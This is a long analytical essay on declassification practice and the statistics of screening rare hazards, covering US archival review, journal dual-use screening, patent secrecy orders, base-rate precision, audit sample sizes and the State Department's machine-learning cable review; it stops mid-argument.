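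The commission's main proposal was a National Declassification Center at the National Archives, where agencies would send old records along with detailed guidance on what to protect. Teams from several agencies could then review a record together instead of mailing it to one another. The commission also proposed a permanent panel of outside advisers, a directive to narrow the "sources and methods" rule, better record-keeping, an ombudsman in each agency to settle disputes, and a law to govern the whole system.

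The government slowly adopted some of the commission's proposals. Congress created an advisory body, the Public Interest Declassification Board, in 2000. President Barack Obama set up the National Declassification Center in December 2009, almost 13 years after the commission proposed it. Congress also created one office to handle disputes over FOIA requests for the whole government, rather than an ombudsman in each agency. It never passed the proposed law on classification, so most of the system still rests on orders that each president can rewrite. The legal duty to protect sources and methods is as broad as before.

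The 1995 order did better than its first year suggested. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises how agencies handle secrets, reported in its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) that agencies had declassified more than a billion pages in just over ten years, almost four times as many as in the previous 15. The deadline for automatic declassification had slipped to the end of 2006 by then, but agencies still faced it, and the prospect of releasing records unread probably sped up the work more than any earlier request to review them.

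The backlog then moved from the agencies to the National Archives. By 2006, about 450 million pages that agencies had already processed were waiting there for staff to prepare them for readers, and about 80 million of those needed referral. The agencies had hired more reviewers, but the Archives had no matching increase. If a custodian judges findings faster, the next step, such as editing out a dangerous detail or warning the people who need to prepare, could likewise become the bottleneck.

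### The staff and the queues since 2024

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff who had declassification as a main duty in fiscal 2024. The largest group, 539, handled FOIA requests. Another 390 worked on the automatic release of old records and 58 on prepublication review. Staff answering individual requests therefore outnumbered those reviewing whole collections, the pattern the commission had complained about in 1997.

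The Office of Government Information Services, the FOIA ombudsman, reported that 25 departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while their backlogs grew by 27%.

The longest waits are probably at the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which hears appeals from people whose requests an agency has refused or ignored. Its members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives. The panel's backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, according to ISCAP (2019). Over the same period, the number it decided each year fell from 49 to 24.

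In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200. The queue shrank by 24, and at that pace it would take about 50 years to clear. On 31 August 2026 the panel released 38 documents from the files of an FBI assistant director under J. Edgar Hoover, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page. The documents date from 1950 to 1975, and the appeal's number is from 2008.

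The panel also has little effect on decisions it does not make itself. According to an analysis of the appeals log published in the online law journal LLRX, agencies don't treat the panel's rulings as precedents, and the panel publishes no real explanation of them. An agency can therefore lose an appeal and keep making the same decision about similar records. About 400 appeals were not ready to be heard because agencies had not yet sent the documents. Three researchers had filed more than two thirds of the pending appeals, presumably because few other people can wait ten years for an answer.

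The Public Interest Declassification Board, the advisory board created in 2000, is still arguing for reform. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes work on overclassification, common standards across agencies and trials of AI in declassification. The board also pressed for the release of papers from the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, including interviews with the president and vice president. The inquiry had wanted these papers made public. In September 2026, on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the appeals panel released newly declassified records from the inquiry's papers.

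Other changes in 2026 dealt with referrals, 29 years after the commission had described the problem. In July, the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026) announced a waiver that lets agencies release most State Department information from 2006 or earlier without asking the department. In August, *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) listed the only agencies that may receive referrals of information more than 25 years old. *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) set out new procedures for the appeals panel. It is too early to tell how much time these changes will save, but the waiver removes a whole step for many records, which adding staff could not have done.

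### How often agencies withheld too much

The appeals panel's decisions are the best-known measure of over-withholding. The National Archives' *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Era Documents* (1998) reports that the panel released more information from 81 of 96 documents, or 84%, in its first two years. The share later fell, and a running total in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* puts it at 64% of 1,195 documents. By 2019 the share had risen again. Of the 3,168 documents the panel had decided by then, it released 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld the agency's decision on 25%. In fiscal 2024 it upheld the agency's decision on 7 of 33 documents.

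So for about three quarters of the documents it judged, the panel decided that an agency was withholding something it could release. This share can't be applied to all government secrets, because requesters choose what to appeal, and a historian who expects to wait a decade will pick documents that look interesting and harmless. A partial release may add only a few sentences. Some documents will also have become safe during the wait, so the agency may have been right when it first refused.

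Most of the panel's members represent departments that keep secrets themselves, so the panel is not especially lenient. It still disagreed with the agencies most of the time.

According to the oversight office's fiscal 2024 report, inspectors found faults in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined at five agencies. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and others included a wrong name on the line that shows who classified the document. A document can have either fault and still contain a real secret. The 34% therefore mostly measures careless marking and is weak evidence of overclassification, although inspectors did find some documents marked to stay secret for the wrong length of time.

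The same inspections found that eight of nine guides telling staff what to classify had some defect. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. One agency's guide met the rules, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

### The records that went back into the vault

The oversight office's 2006 audit is more useful because it reassessed a sample of decisions. From 1999, agencies had searched files already open to the public at the National Archives and presidential libraries for secrets that should not have been released, and had removed at least 25,315 records. Two of the agreements governing these searches were classified. The audit began after a researcher, Matthew Aid, complained that historical records were disappearing.

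The auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They judged that 64% contained information that met the standard for secrecy, so earlier reviewers had been wrong to release them. They also judged that later reviewers had clearly been wrong to withdraw another 24%, and that the remaining 12% were questionable.

The 24% includes 134 records that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had properly released and then made secret again when the rules forbade it. The auditors counted all of these as wrong, even though some might have met the standard for secrecy. Without the 134, the share of clear mistakes falls to about 15%.

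The sample also overrepresented small searches. The Air Force accounted for 70% of the withdrawals but only 30% of the sample, and it made clear mistakes less often (8%) than the CIA did in its largest search (32%). If the five sampled searches are weighted by size, very roughly 71% of the withdrawals were right, 17% were questionable and 12% were wrong.

Many of the mistakes came from matching words instead of thinking about harm. In the CIA's largest search, reviewers withdrew some records just because they contained the word "intelligence", and others just because a CIA official was on the list of people who had received a copy, often 50 years earlier. The CIA also withdrew documents it knew were harmless, so that the gaps wouldn't reveal which documents were sensitive.

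Some disagreements came from the standard for secrecy itself. Staff at the Kennedy Library flagged 405 released documents as possible secrets and sent them to the agencies concerned, which cleared 319 for release in full. Yet the auditors judged that 98% of the library's withdrawals in their sample met the standard. The most likely explanation is that a record can qualify for secrecy and still be safe to release. The auditors likewise noted that reviewers across the searches usually asked whether they could keep a record secret, but seldom whether they should.

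Most of the original mistaken releases happened because reviewers lacked the expertise to recognise another agency's secrets. When agencies later searched the open files, they were also more likely to withdraw a record wrongly if the supposed secret belonged to another agency.

### How often nuclear secrets got out

The Energy Department ran the largest search for secrets released by mistake. A 1998 law required it to tell Congress about any nuclear weapons information that had come out by accident when other agencies opened their files. The department's reviewers read pages that were already public.

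Early on, reviewers found very little. In about 52 million pages, they found 25 documents with roughly 40 classified pages between them, according to the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999). The documents included details of materials and design that could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and they had been open to readers for one to four years. The department found no direct evidence that anyone had used the information.

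By 2006 the reviewers had covered 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to figures that the historian William Burr obtained and Aftergood (2006) reported in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*. They had found 2,766 documents with nuclear secrets. The review cost about $3,300 for each page withdrawn, which implies that they withdrew about 6,700 pages, or one in every 30,000.

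The reading itself cost about 11 cents a page, far less than ordinary line-by-line review, probably because the reviewers were looking for only one kind of secret. A hazard review with a short, precise list of dangers might save money in the same way, but it would miss any danger not on the list.

The rate of one page in 30,000 is an average, and collections differed widely. The Department of Energy told Congress that reviewers had found 9 pages with nuclear secrets among the 2,591,400 in one set of microfilm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) calls this a vanishingly small error rate, well within what sensible risk management would accept. The next report listed 736 pages with nuclear secrets among about 465,000, a rate more than 450 times as high. Because the mistakes were clustered, an auditor who checked only the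 microfilm would not have known how bad the other files were.

These rates also don't show how good the original reviewers were at catching nuclear secrets, because they leave out the secrets that the reviewers did catch. If the files held very few secrets, even a careless reviewer would have released very few. Comparing one page in 30,000 with the appeals panel's three quarters also doesn't show that agencies withheld thousands of times too much, because the first figure is a share of all the pages in a search and the second is a share of only the documents that somebody appealed.

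### The case for caution

Officials who withhold too much can reasonably argue that a mistaken release is permanent. In 2005 the CIA learned that a researcher had put a collection of declassified documents online. It had 254 records removed from the shelves at the National Archives, but it could not recall copies that people had already made. The auditors warned that withdrawing a record can make things worse by showing an adversary which old papers deserve a closer look.

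Reviewers also cannot always see why a page is dangerous. In 1998 the Air Force and the CIA discovered that released records had exposed sensitive ways of collecting intelligence. Reviewers from several agencies, including the Air Force, had read the records without noticing the problem. A reviewer who knows this can happen has some reason to hold back a page that merely looks odd.

The commission agreed that some information justifies zero tolerance of risk. Burr, who has spent much of his career trying to get records released, called the effort to retrieve nuclear design information understandable. He doubted that an adversary would have found those few pages in such a large archive, and thought clearer guidelines would have kept the search away from material with little or no sensitivity. The size of the collection would give less protection to a scientific AI's findings, because anyone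 could search them by computer from the day they came out.

The argument is much weaker for ordinary records. The oversight office said that the designers of the 1995 system had not expected "zero defects". They accepted that some secrets would slip out, because age had reduced the harm and agencies could exempt the most sensitive files in advance. The commission also argued that people can guard important secrets more easily, and take them more seriously, when there are fewer secrets overall. A reviewer who checks a 1950s distribution list as closely as a bomb design has less attention left for the bomb design.

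An individual reviewer has little reason to make that distinction. The 1998 law required the Energy Department to report accidental releases of nuclear information to Congress, including the number of pages, but did not require a count of pages that agencies had kept secret unnecessarily. A reviewer who releases a doubtful page may appear in such a report, while one who withholds it will very likely hear nothing more unless a historian appeals and the panel reaches the case years later.

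## What does the rarity of hazards do to a screening system?

If hazardous findings are rare enough, even a careful reviewer will flag mostly harmless ones. The reviewer may mistake only a small share of the harmless findings for hazards, but there are so many harmless findings that these mistakes outnumber the real hazards. How serious this problem is depends mainly on the base rate, the share of all findings that are hazardous.

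Nobody has measured how often a scientific AI's findings are hazardous. The nearest evidence comes from scientific journals and the US patent office, which have screened large numbers of submissions for danger.

### What journals have flagged

In 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly at American journals, agreed to look out for papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits, and to change or reject them if necessary. They found very few. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected some of the numbers. The American Society for Microbiology gave an extra biosecurity review to 3 of 16,000 sampled manuscripts, or about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group saw a possible dual use in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason.

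The microbiology society's 16 journals have one of the more thorough screening systems. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words, such as the names of listed pathogens, and a person goes through a set of questions about possible misuse. The editor-in-chief reviews anything flagged, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former government biosecurity advisers. Gordon, Casini and colleagues reported in *Biorisk Management Case Study* (2023) that these journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

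Outright refusals elsewhere are almost as rare. Harris (2016) knew of two in more than a decade. In the same period, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to judge only six manuscripts. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, editors sometimes persuade authors to remove or change details, so the count of refusals understates what screening achieves.

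Flag rates this low could mean that dangerous manuscripts are rare or that editors don't recognise them. Harris cited a survey in which only 11 of 127 editors had any experience of biosecurity review. *One Study, Two Paths* describes another survey, in which 7.7% of 155 journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. Authors are not much better prepared. British researchers who held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists found that very few had thought about how somebody might misuse their work.

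Harris also pointed out that everyone involved has a reason to let a paper through. Authors need publications, editors believe in open science, and funders don't like to restrict work they have paid for. Rappert added that reviewers tend to assume a paper's benefits but want evidence of its risks. They also judge one manuscript at a time, and since most science advances in small steps, somebody can nearly always argue that earlier work had already revealed the danger.

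Some hazardous work may never reach an editor. In a 2007 survey of members of a large American scientific society, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. But only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer.

A much broader search gives a higher rate. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened 52,713 biology preprints, papers posted online before journal review. A keyword filter kept 2,361 of these, and a language model scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and flagged 232. If the other filtered papers were similar, the model would flag about 1% of all the preprints, 27 times the rate at the Nature journals.

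This 1% is very likely too high as a base rate. The model flagged content related to dual-use topics, and nobody checked on a large scale whether the flagged papers would help an attacker. Many were probably ordinary studies of how a virus infects its host. But the model could also have missed hazardous papers, because it was given only titles and abstracts, and the details most useful to an attacker are usually in the methods.

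The journals' figures are compatible with a wide range of base rates of hazards. Suppose all 28 papers flagged at the Nature journals were hazardous. If the editors caught 95% of the hazards, there were about 29 among the 74,000 submissions, or one in 2,500. If they caught only 10%, there were 280, or one in 264. If all 28 were instead false alarms, the flags are no evidence that any of the submissions were hazardous.

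### Patents and secrecy orders

The US government can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention by placing a secrecy order on the patent application. The legal test is whether the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025).

The patent office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before, according to congressional testimony by Squires (2026), which implies about 466,000 in fiscal 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 356 new secrecy orders for fiscal 2024, or about one for every 1,300 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower rate of about 50 orders for 600,000 applications a year, or one in 12,000. The two application totals probably reflect different ways of counting,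 but most of the gap between the rates comes from the number of orders.

That number has changed quickly. Agencies obtained 45 new orders in fiscal 2020, 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. Inventions are unlikely to have become eight times as dangerous in four years, so the agencies probably changed what they wanted to protect. Outsiders can't easily check this. When the Federation of American Scientists wrote about the 2018 orders, the government had not released its current criteria.

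Secrecy orders are also a poor measure of hazard in the sense used here. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 orders in 2024, and a better sonar may be worth hiding from a rival navy even if it is useless to a terrorist.

The rates for the journals, preprints and patents range from about one in 100 to one in 12,000. One in 1,000 is a reasonable working base rate, but a scientific AI's true rate would depend on the questions it studies. It might produce dozens of hazardous findings in a month spent on how viruses evade vaccines and none in a month spent on prime numbers.

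### Ten hazards among 10,000 findings

Suppose a scientific AI produces 10,000 findings, 10 of them hazardous. A reviewer flags 95% of the hazardous findings (the hit rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). Those rates would be impressive for work this difficult.

On average, the reviewer flags 9.5 of the 10 hazardous findings. The reviewer also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is 499.5. That makes 509 flagged findings, of which fewer than 10 are hazardous. The precision, meaning the share of flagged findings that are hazardous, is just under 2%. In general:

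precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The table gives the precision for other base rates and false alarm rates, with the hit rate kept at 95%.

| Base rate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.94% | 8.7% |

Catching more hazards barely improves precision. If the reviewer in the example caught all 10, precision would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make even half of the flags correct, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless findings.

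Doctors who screen healthy people know that most positive results can be false when a disease is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. The same thing happens with software that detects AI-generated images. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a system that combined several detectors had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, they would make up 13% of the images flagged by the combined system and 57% of those flagged by the single detector.

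People who sell or study screening tools often leave out precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) criticizes this omission in the case of tools that courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. The main validation studies usually report a general accuracy score, but rarely the precision at the threshold a court would use. A custodian choosing a tool for hazard review should ask for its false alarm rate on ordinary findings, because a tool with a high accuracy score could have any of the precisions in the table.

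### Moving the threshold

The best-known official study of this problem is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The US Energy Department wanted to use polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories for spies. The report worked through a case with 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, the same base rate as in the example above. It assumed a test more accurate than any real polygraph was likely to be.

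If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees would fail, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the laboratories to rely on.

The base rate mattered more than the test's accuracy or threshold. If half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. Among the laboratory employees who failed, no more than about 5% would be guilty. A tool that works well on suspicious cases can therefore produce mostly false alarms when it is used on everything a scientific AI produces.

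The council found that several agencies had set their polygraphs so that very few people failed. It accepted that this might still deter some spies, as long as nobody knew how lenient the test was. Journals also flag very few manuscripts, but deterrence helps them less, because most people who write hazardous papers are not trying to evade detection.

A screen with low precision can still be useful. The review in the example cuts the number of findings that need close study from 10,000 to 509. Twenty experts who each judge five findings a week could get through those in about five weeks, whereas all 10,000 would take them nearly two years. The 9,491 findings that pass contain about half a hazardous finding on average, so the chance that any one of them is hazardous is one in 19,000, down from one in 1,000 before the review.

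All this assumes somebody will study the flagged findings properly. The council noted that medicine uses imperfect screening tests for rare diseases mainly when doctors can follow a positive result with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy. There was no such test for spies. The follow-up for findings is expert judgement, which is better than a quick screen but slow. The experts will also see about 53 harmless findings for each hazardous one, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that people who deal with many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. A custodian who can't do the follow-up will probably just withhold all 509 flagged findings, about 500 of which are harmless.

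### When is it worth withholding a finding?

Whether to withhold a finding with a 2% chance of being hazardous depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing a hazardous finding costs H, and withholding a harmless one costs B, the benefit that people lose. Let p be the probability, after review, that the finding is hazardous. The expected cost of releasing it is p × H, and the expected cost of withholding it is (1 − p) × B. Withholding is therefore the better choice when:

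p × H > (1 − p) × B

This is the same as:

p > B / (B + H)

For instance, if B is $1 million and H is $1 billion, the threshold is 1 in 1,001. The custodian should withhold the flagged findings, which each have about a 1 in 54 chance of being hazardous, and release the rest, which each have a 1 in 19,000 chance. If H is only $20 million, the threshold is 1 in 21, and the custodian should release even the flagged findings.

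With the reviewer in the example, the review affects the decision only if H is between about 53 and 19,000 times B. Below that range, the custodian should release everything. Above it, the custodian should withhold everything, including the findings that passed.

For some hazards, H could be far above the range. A finding that helped somebody start a pandemic could kill millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If H is $1 trillion and B is still $1 million, the threshold is about one in a million. To justify releasing anything, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than about one hazard in 1,000, and nobody has shown that a reviewer can do that.

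The rule can't determine B and H, which depend partly on how much people value safety, knowledge and health. The National Research Council thought that elected officials, or people they choose, should make the equivalent judgement about polygraphs. An AI company that sets its own threshold makes this judgement for everybody.

### Does a large enough harm justify withholding everything?

One reason for doubt is that H is an average over all hazardous findings, and most of them will never lead to a disaster. A malicious reader would have to notice the finding, understand it, obtain the materials and use them successfully. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and one in 10,000 releases of this kind would cause one, that risk adds $1 billion to H. The figures are invented, but they show that a terrible worst case does not by itself put H above the range where review is useful. Someone who thinks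 a single release is quite likely to cause a pandemic would still have a strong case for withholding.

The lost benefits may also be larger than they seem. If each harmless finding is worth $1 million, withholding all 9,990 costs about $10 billion. If H is $1 trillion, releasing the 10 hazardous ones costs far more, $10 trillion. But some harmless findings help prevent disasters. If one in 10,000 would prevent a $1 trillion pandemic, for example by leading to a vaccine, the average value of B rises from $1 million to $101 million. The threshold rises to about 1 in 9,900, and the custodian should again release the findings that passed review.

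Secrecy can also damage cooperation between countries. By 2011 two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and officials had to decide whether to allow full publication. Harris noted that the US biosecurity board and the World Health Organization both worried that restricting the results could jeopardise a new agreement, which countries had reached after years of debate, to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic.

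If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the rule is to withhold any finding with the slightest chance of contributing to it. That would have blocked nearly all of the 16,000 microbiology manuscripts, and probably most of modern medicine. Few people would accept that. As Rappert pointed out, governments took sweeping measures against unlikely terrorist attacks after 2001, but they did not restrict biology papers in the same way.

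Withholding a finding achieves less if somebody else will soon publish it. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) describes an editor who rejected a manuscript about hiding smallpox virus from the usual tests, after the author refused to make enough changes. The author then published it elsewhere. The same editor also rejected a paper on anthrax attacks. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and an author who turns to another journal hasn't made an independent discovery. But a custodian's rivals may have similar models. One estimate put Chinese models about 90 days behind. If rivals are that close, withholding might gain only a few months.

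The chance of rediscovery lowers both B and H. If others would soon publish a finding anyway, withholding it prevents less harm if it is hazardous and loses less benefit if it is harmless. If B and H both shrink by 90%, the threshold does not change. Rediscovery strengthens the case for release only if hazardous findings are easier to rediscover than harmless ones, or if secrecy has its own costs, such as guards and repeated reviews. Even then, a 90% chance of rediscovery would reduce an H of $1 trillion only to $100 billion.

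Who makes the rediscovery may matter more. If an attacker secretly finds the same weakness, withholding it has kept only the defenders uninformed. This is a good reason to tell the people who can fix the problem, as AI companies did with the weaknesses they found in encryption.

The best argument for caution is that a custodian can reverse a decision to withhold but not a release. If the custodian expects to learn more soon, waiting until then may cost much less than B. Suppose a month's delay costs $10,000 instead of the full $1 million. With H at $1 billion, the probability of danger that justifies waiting a month falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, provided the month is long enough to settle whether the finding is dangerous.

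The biosecurity board, for example, quickly reversed its advice on the bird flu papers. In late 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out certain details. In March 2012 it supported full publication of revised versions, citing new information about the risks and benefits. The vote on one paper was 12 to 6, and a dissenting member complained that the board had mostly been looking for a way out of a difficult situation. The reversal therefore had other causes besides new information. Limited release was also hard to arrange, because nobody had the authority to decide who should see the missing details.

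Researchers who discovered a new botulinum toxin in 2013 published their paper without the toxin's genetic sequence because no treatment worked against it. They planned to withhold the sequence until somebody had developed an antitoxin.

In peacetime, the government must by law renew each secrecy order on a patent every year, but it renews most of them year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). In fiscal 2024, the patent office rescinded 40 orders, and 6,471 were still in effect at the end of the year. At that pace, lifting them all would take about 160 years, even if the office imposed no new ones.

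The government has quickly reversed secrecy decisions when the reason for them disappeared. After the Second World War it rescinded 6,575 wartime orders, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*. But few scientific hazards end as clearly as a war, and individual reviewers gain little by reopening an old decision. A custodian who plans to withhold a finding temporarily should therefore count most of B as lost, unless the hold ends on a fixed date or somebody has a duty to end it.

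### How many clean checks does an audit need?

Everything so far depends on error rates that somebody has to measure. The usual method is an audit sample, a random selection of decided cases that somebody judges again. Among released findings, the auditor looks for misses, meaning hazardous findings that the reviewer let through.

If a share m of the released findings are hazardous, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is:

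(1 − m)^n ≈ e^(−mn)

This chance falls to 5% when m × n is about 3. An auditor who checks n findings and finds no misses can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from a new operation. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of up to about 3%.

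To show that fewer than one release in 10,000 is a miss, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 releases and find no misses. That is three times as many findings as the AI produced in the example. Checking them would take the 20 experts almost six years at one expert-day per finding, and more than 20 years at the lattice panel's estimated pace. If the auditor finds one miss, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 checks with no other misses.

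Smaller audits can mislead. Suppose a reviewer releases everything without reading it. With a base rate of one in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 released findings would contain no hazards 37% of the time, and the reviewer's work would then look perfect. An auditor would have to check 3,000 released findings and find no hazards to show that the review is better than releasing everything unread.

The same difficulty arises with the government's old files. About one page in 30,000 contains nuclear secrets, so a random sample of 30,000 pages would include no such page more than a third of the time.

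If an auditor recognises only half of the hazards, 30,000 clean checks provide only as much evidence as 15,000 by an auditor who recognises them all. The problem is worse if the auditor and the reviewer miss the same findings, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people looking for rare targets tend to make related mistakes. An auditor with a 5% false alarm rate would also raise about 1,500 false alarms in 30,000 checks, and somebody would have to settle each one.

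*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/n rule as too pessimistic, especially when somebody combines several estimates, because the pessimism accumulates. That objection is fair if the goal is a best guess, but weaker when a custodian wants to assure the public that dangerous releases are very rare, because the public wants to know how high the rate could plausibly be.

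Auditors can also use what they already know, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* explains. If earlier experience is equivalent to 20,000 clean checks, an auditor needs only about 10,000 more. But a new scientific AI has no earlier record, and a new version may work on different subjects, so last year's clean checks may provide little evidence about it.

Another test, which takes far less work than 30,000 checks, is to plant known hazards among the findings and count how many the reviewer catches. By the same rule, catching all 60 of 60 planted hazards shows that the hit rate is above 95%. If the base rate is one in 1,000, fewer than about one release in 19,000 should then be hazardous. But the custodian has to know the base rate, and the planted hazards have to resemble the real ones. A reviewer may recognise a famous bird flu experiment and still miss a danger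 that nobody has seen before. The test also requires somebody to collect 60 hazardous findings and show them to reviewers, which is a security risk.

Over-withholding is much easier to measure. About 98% of the 509 flagged findings are harmless, so if the custodian withheld them all, a random sample of 50 would contain about 49 that were safe to release. The 20 experts could check all 50 in half a week.

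## How well has software done at reviewing secret records?

Since 2023 the US State Department has used machine-learning software to help decide which of its old diplomatic cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies, can be declassified. This is probably the best-documented case of software reviewing records for release, because the department published the size and result of each check its staff made on the first full batch, which few other agencies have done.

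Staff could not keep up without software. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's review of old records, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that his reviewers could get through at most eight million pages a year, a little over one terabyte of data. The Clinton presidential library holds about 4 terabytes of digital records, many of which need the department's review, and the Obama library holds 250 terabytes. The number of cables due for review would also rise, from just over 100,000 a year to more than 650,000 by 2030. Staff had already more than doubled their speed on paper records by using less strict methods, but Charlston did not think gains of that size would be enough.

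### How the cable system works

In 2020 and 2021, reviewers went through the secret cables from 1995 and 1996 and marked each one for release or exemption. Data scientists then used these decisions to train the software to tell the two groups apart. The software can sort cables but can't write text, and Charlston stressed that it does not understand what it sorts.

The software gives each new cable a score between 0 and 1. The score is near 0 if the cable resembles those that people released and near 1 if it resembles those they exempted. Two thresholds divide the cables into three groups. The thresholds are 0.10 and 0.90 in the diagram that Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) drew for *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*. A cable that scores 0.07 goes for release, one that scores 0.97 stays secret, and one that scores 0.35 goes to a person.

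Moving the thresholds closer together saves work, because fewer cables fall between them, but it causes more mistakes. The department set them so that, on cables people had already judged, about 1% of the software's confident decisions would be wrong.

The test used more than 78,000 cables from 1997, which people had reviewed in 2022. When the software marked a cable for release with high confidence, the human reviewers had made the same decision 99.29% of the time. When it marked a cable to stay secret with high confidence, they had agreed 81.43% of the time. Charlston said the lower figure was deliberate. People would check every exemption, so an unnecessary one would add a few minutes of reading, but nobody would reread most of the releases.

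Officials usually gave the public a single overall figure. One official told Government Executive (2023) that the software had agreed with people about 96% of the time. Eric Stein, the official who came up with the idea, put the agreement rate at 97% to 99% in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, a Microsoft-sponsored article. At an event in October 2023, Stein said that some of the remaining 3% were faults in the data, not bad decisions, according to Federal News Network.

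### Two rounds with the 1998 cables

The department first used the software live on the 121,536 secret cables from 1998. World events and the department's concerns had changed, so in March 2023 staff reviewed a sample by hand and the data scientists adjusted the software to match. It then scored all the cables in 20 minutes, a job that would have taken Charlston's team about a year.

In this first round the software marked 72,891 cables for release (60%) and 1,427 for exemption (1%). It could not classify the other 47,218 (39%). Many of these were ambiguous enough that experts might have disagreed about them. Others contained another agency's secrets, which the algorithm had trouble classifying.

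Staff then checked a random sample of the releases and all of the exemptions, and the data scientists used the results to retrain the software. In the second round it marked 91% for release and 1% for exemption, and left only 8% undecided. Staff checked its decisions again. The table compares the agreement they found with the agreement the department expected from earlier tests.

| Decisions checked | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
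|---|---|---|---|
| First round, releases | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| First round, exemptions | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Second round, releases | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Second round, exemptions | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

Three of the four checks went better than expected. In the fourth, reviewers disagreed with about 170 of the 405 exemptions. Stehle and colleagues attributed this to the reviewers misinterpreting the guidance on what to declassify, and reported that the problem went away once the department explained its policy again. They did not give a corrected figure.

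If that explanation is right, people were about to release perhaps 170 cables that the guidance protected, and the software's disagreement with them exposed the mistake. Charlston had noticed the same benefit earlier, writing that the project was drawing attention to human inconsistencies. But the explanation also makes the other checks harder to trust. If the people who checked the releases had misread the guidance in the same way, they would have approved some cables that should have stayed secret, and the 99.5% figure would be too high.

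By the end, people had decided on about 20% of the cables, releasing 18% and exempting 2%. The department released the other 80% on the software's judgement, and no cable stayed secret without a person's agreement. These decisions covered only the department's own secrets, since a cable containing another agency's information still had to go to that agency.

Reducing the reading by 80% is impressive, but the growing number of cables will soon offset the reduction. If people still have to read a fifth of the cables in 2030, they will read about 130,000, more than the entire 1998 batch.

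### A score of 98% for releasing everything

The department exempted only about 2% of the 1998 cables, so software that released every cable unread would have agreed with the final decisions about 98% of the time. If the 1997 cables had a similar share of secrets, the same software would have scored higher than the 96% that officials reported for the pilot. Stehle and colleagues put the accuracy of the accepted decisions on the 1998 cables at 99%, give or take one point. The bottom of that range, 98%, is about the score for releasing everything.

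A custodian needs to know what share of the cables that deserved exemption slipped through. Nobody has published this, but the second check on releases allows a rough estimate. Suppose that every disagreement in it was a true miss, meaning that the software had released a cable that should have stayed secret:
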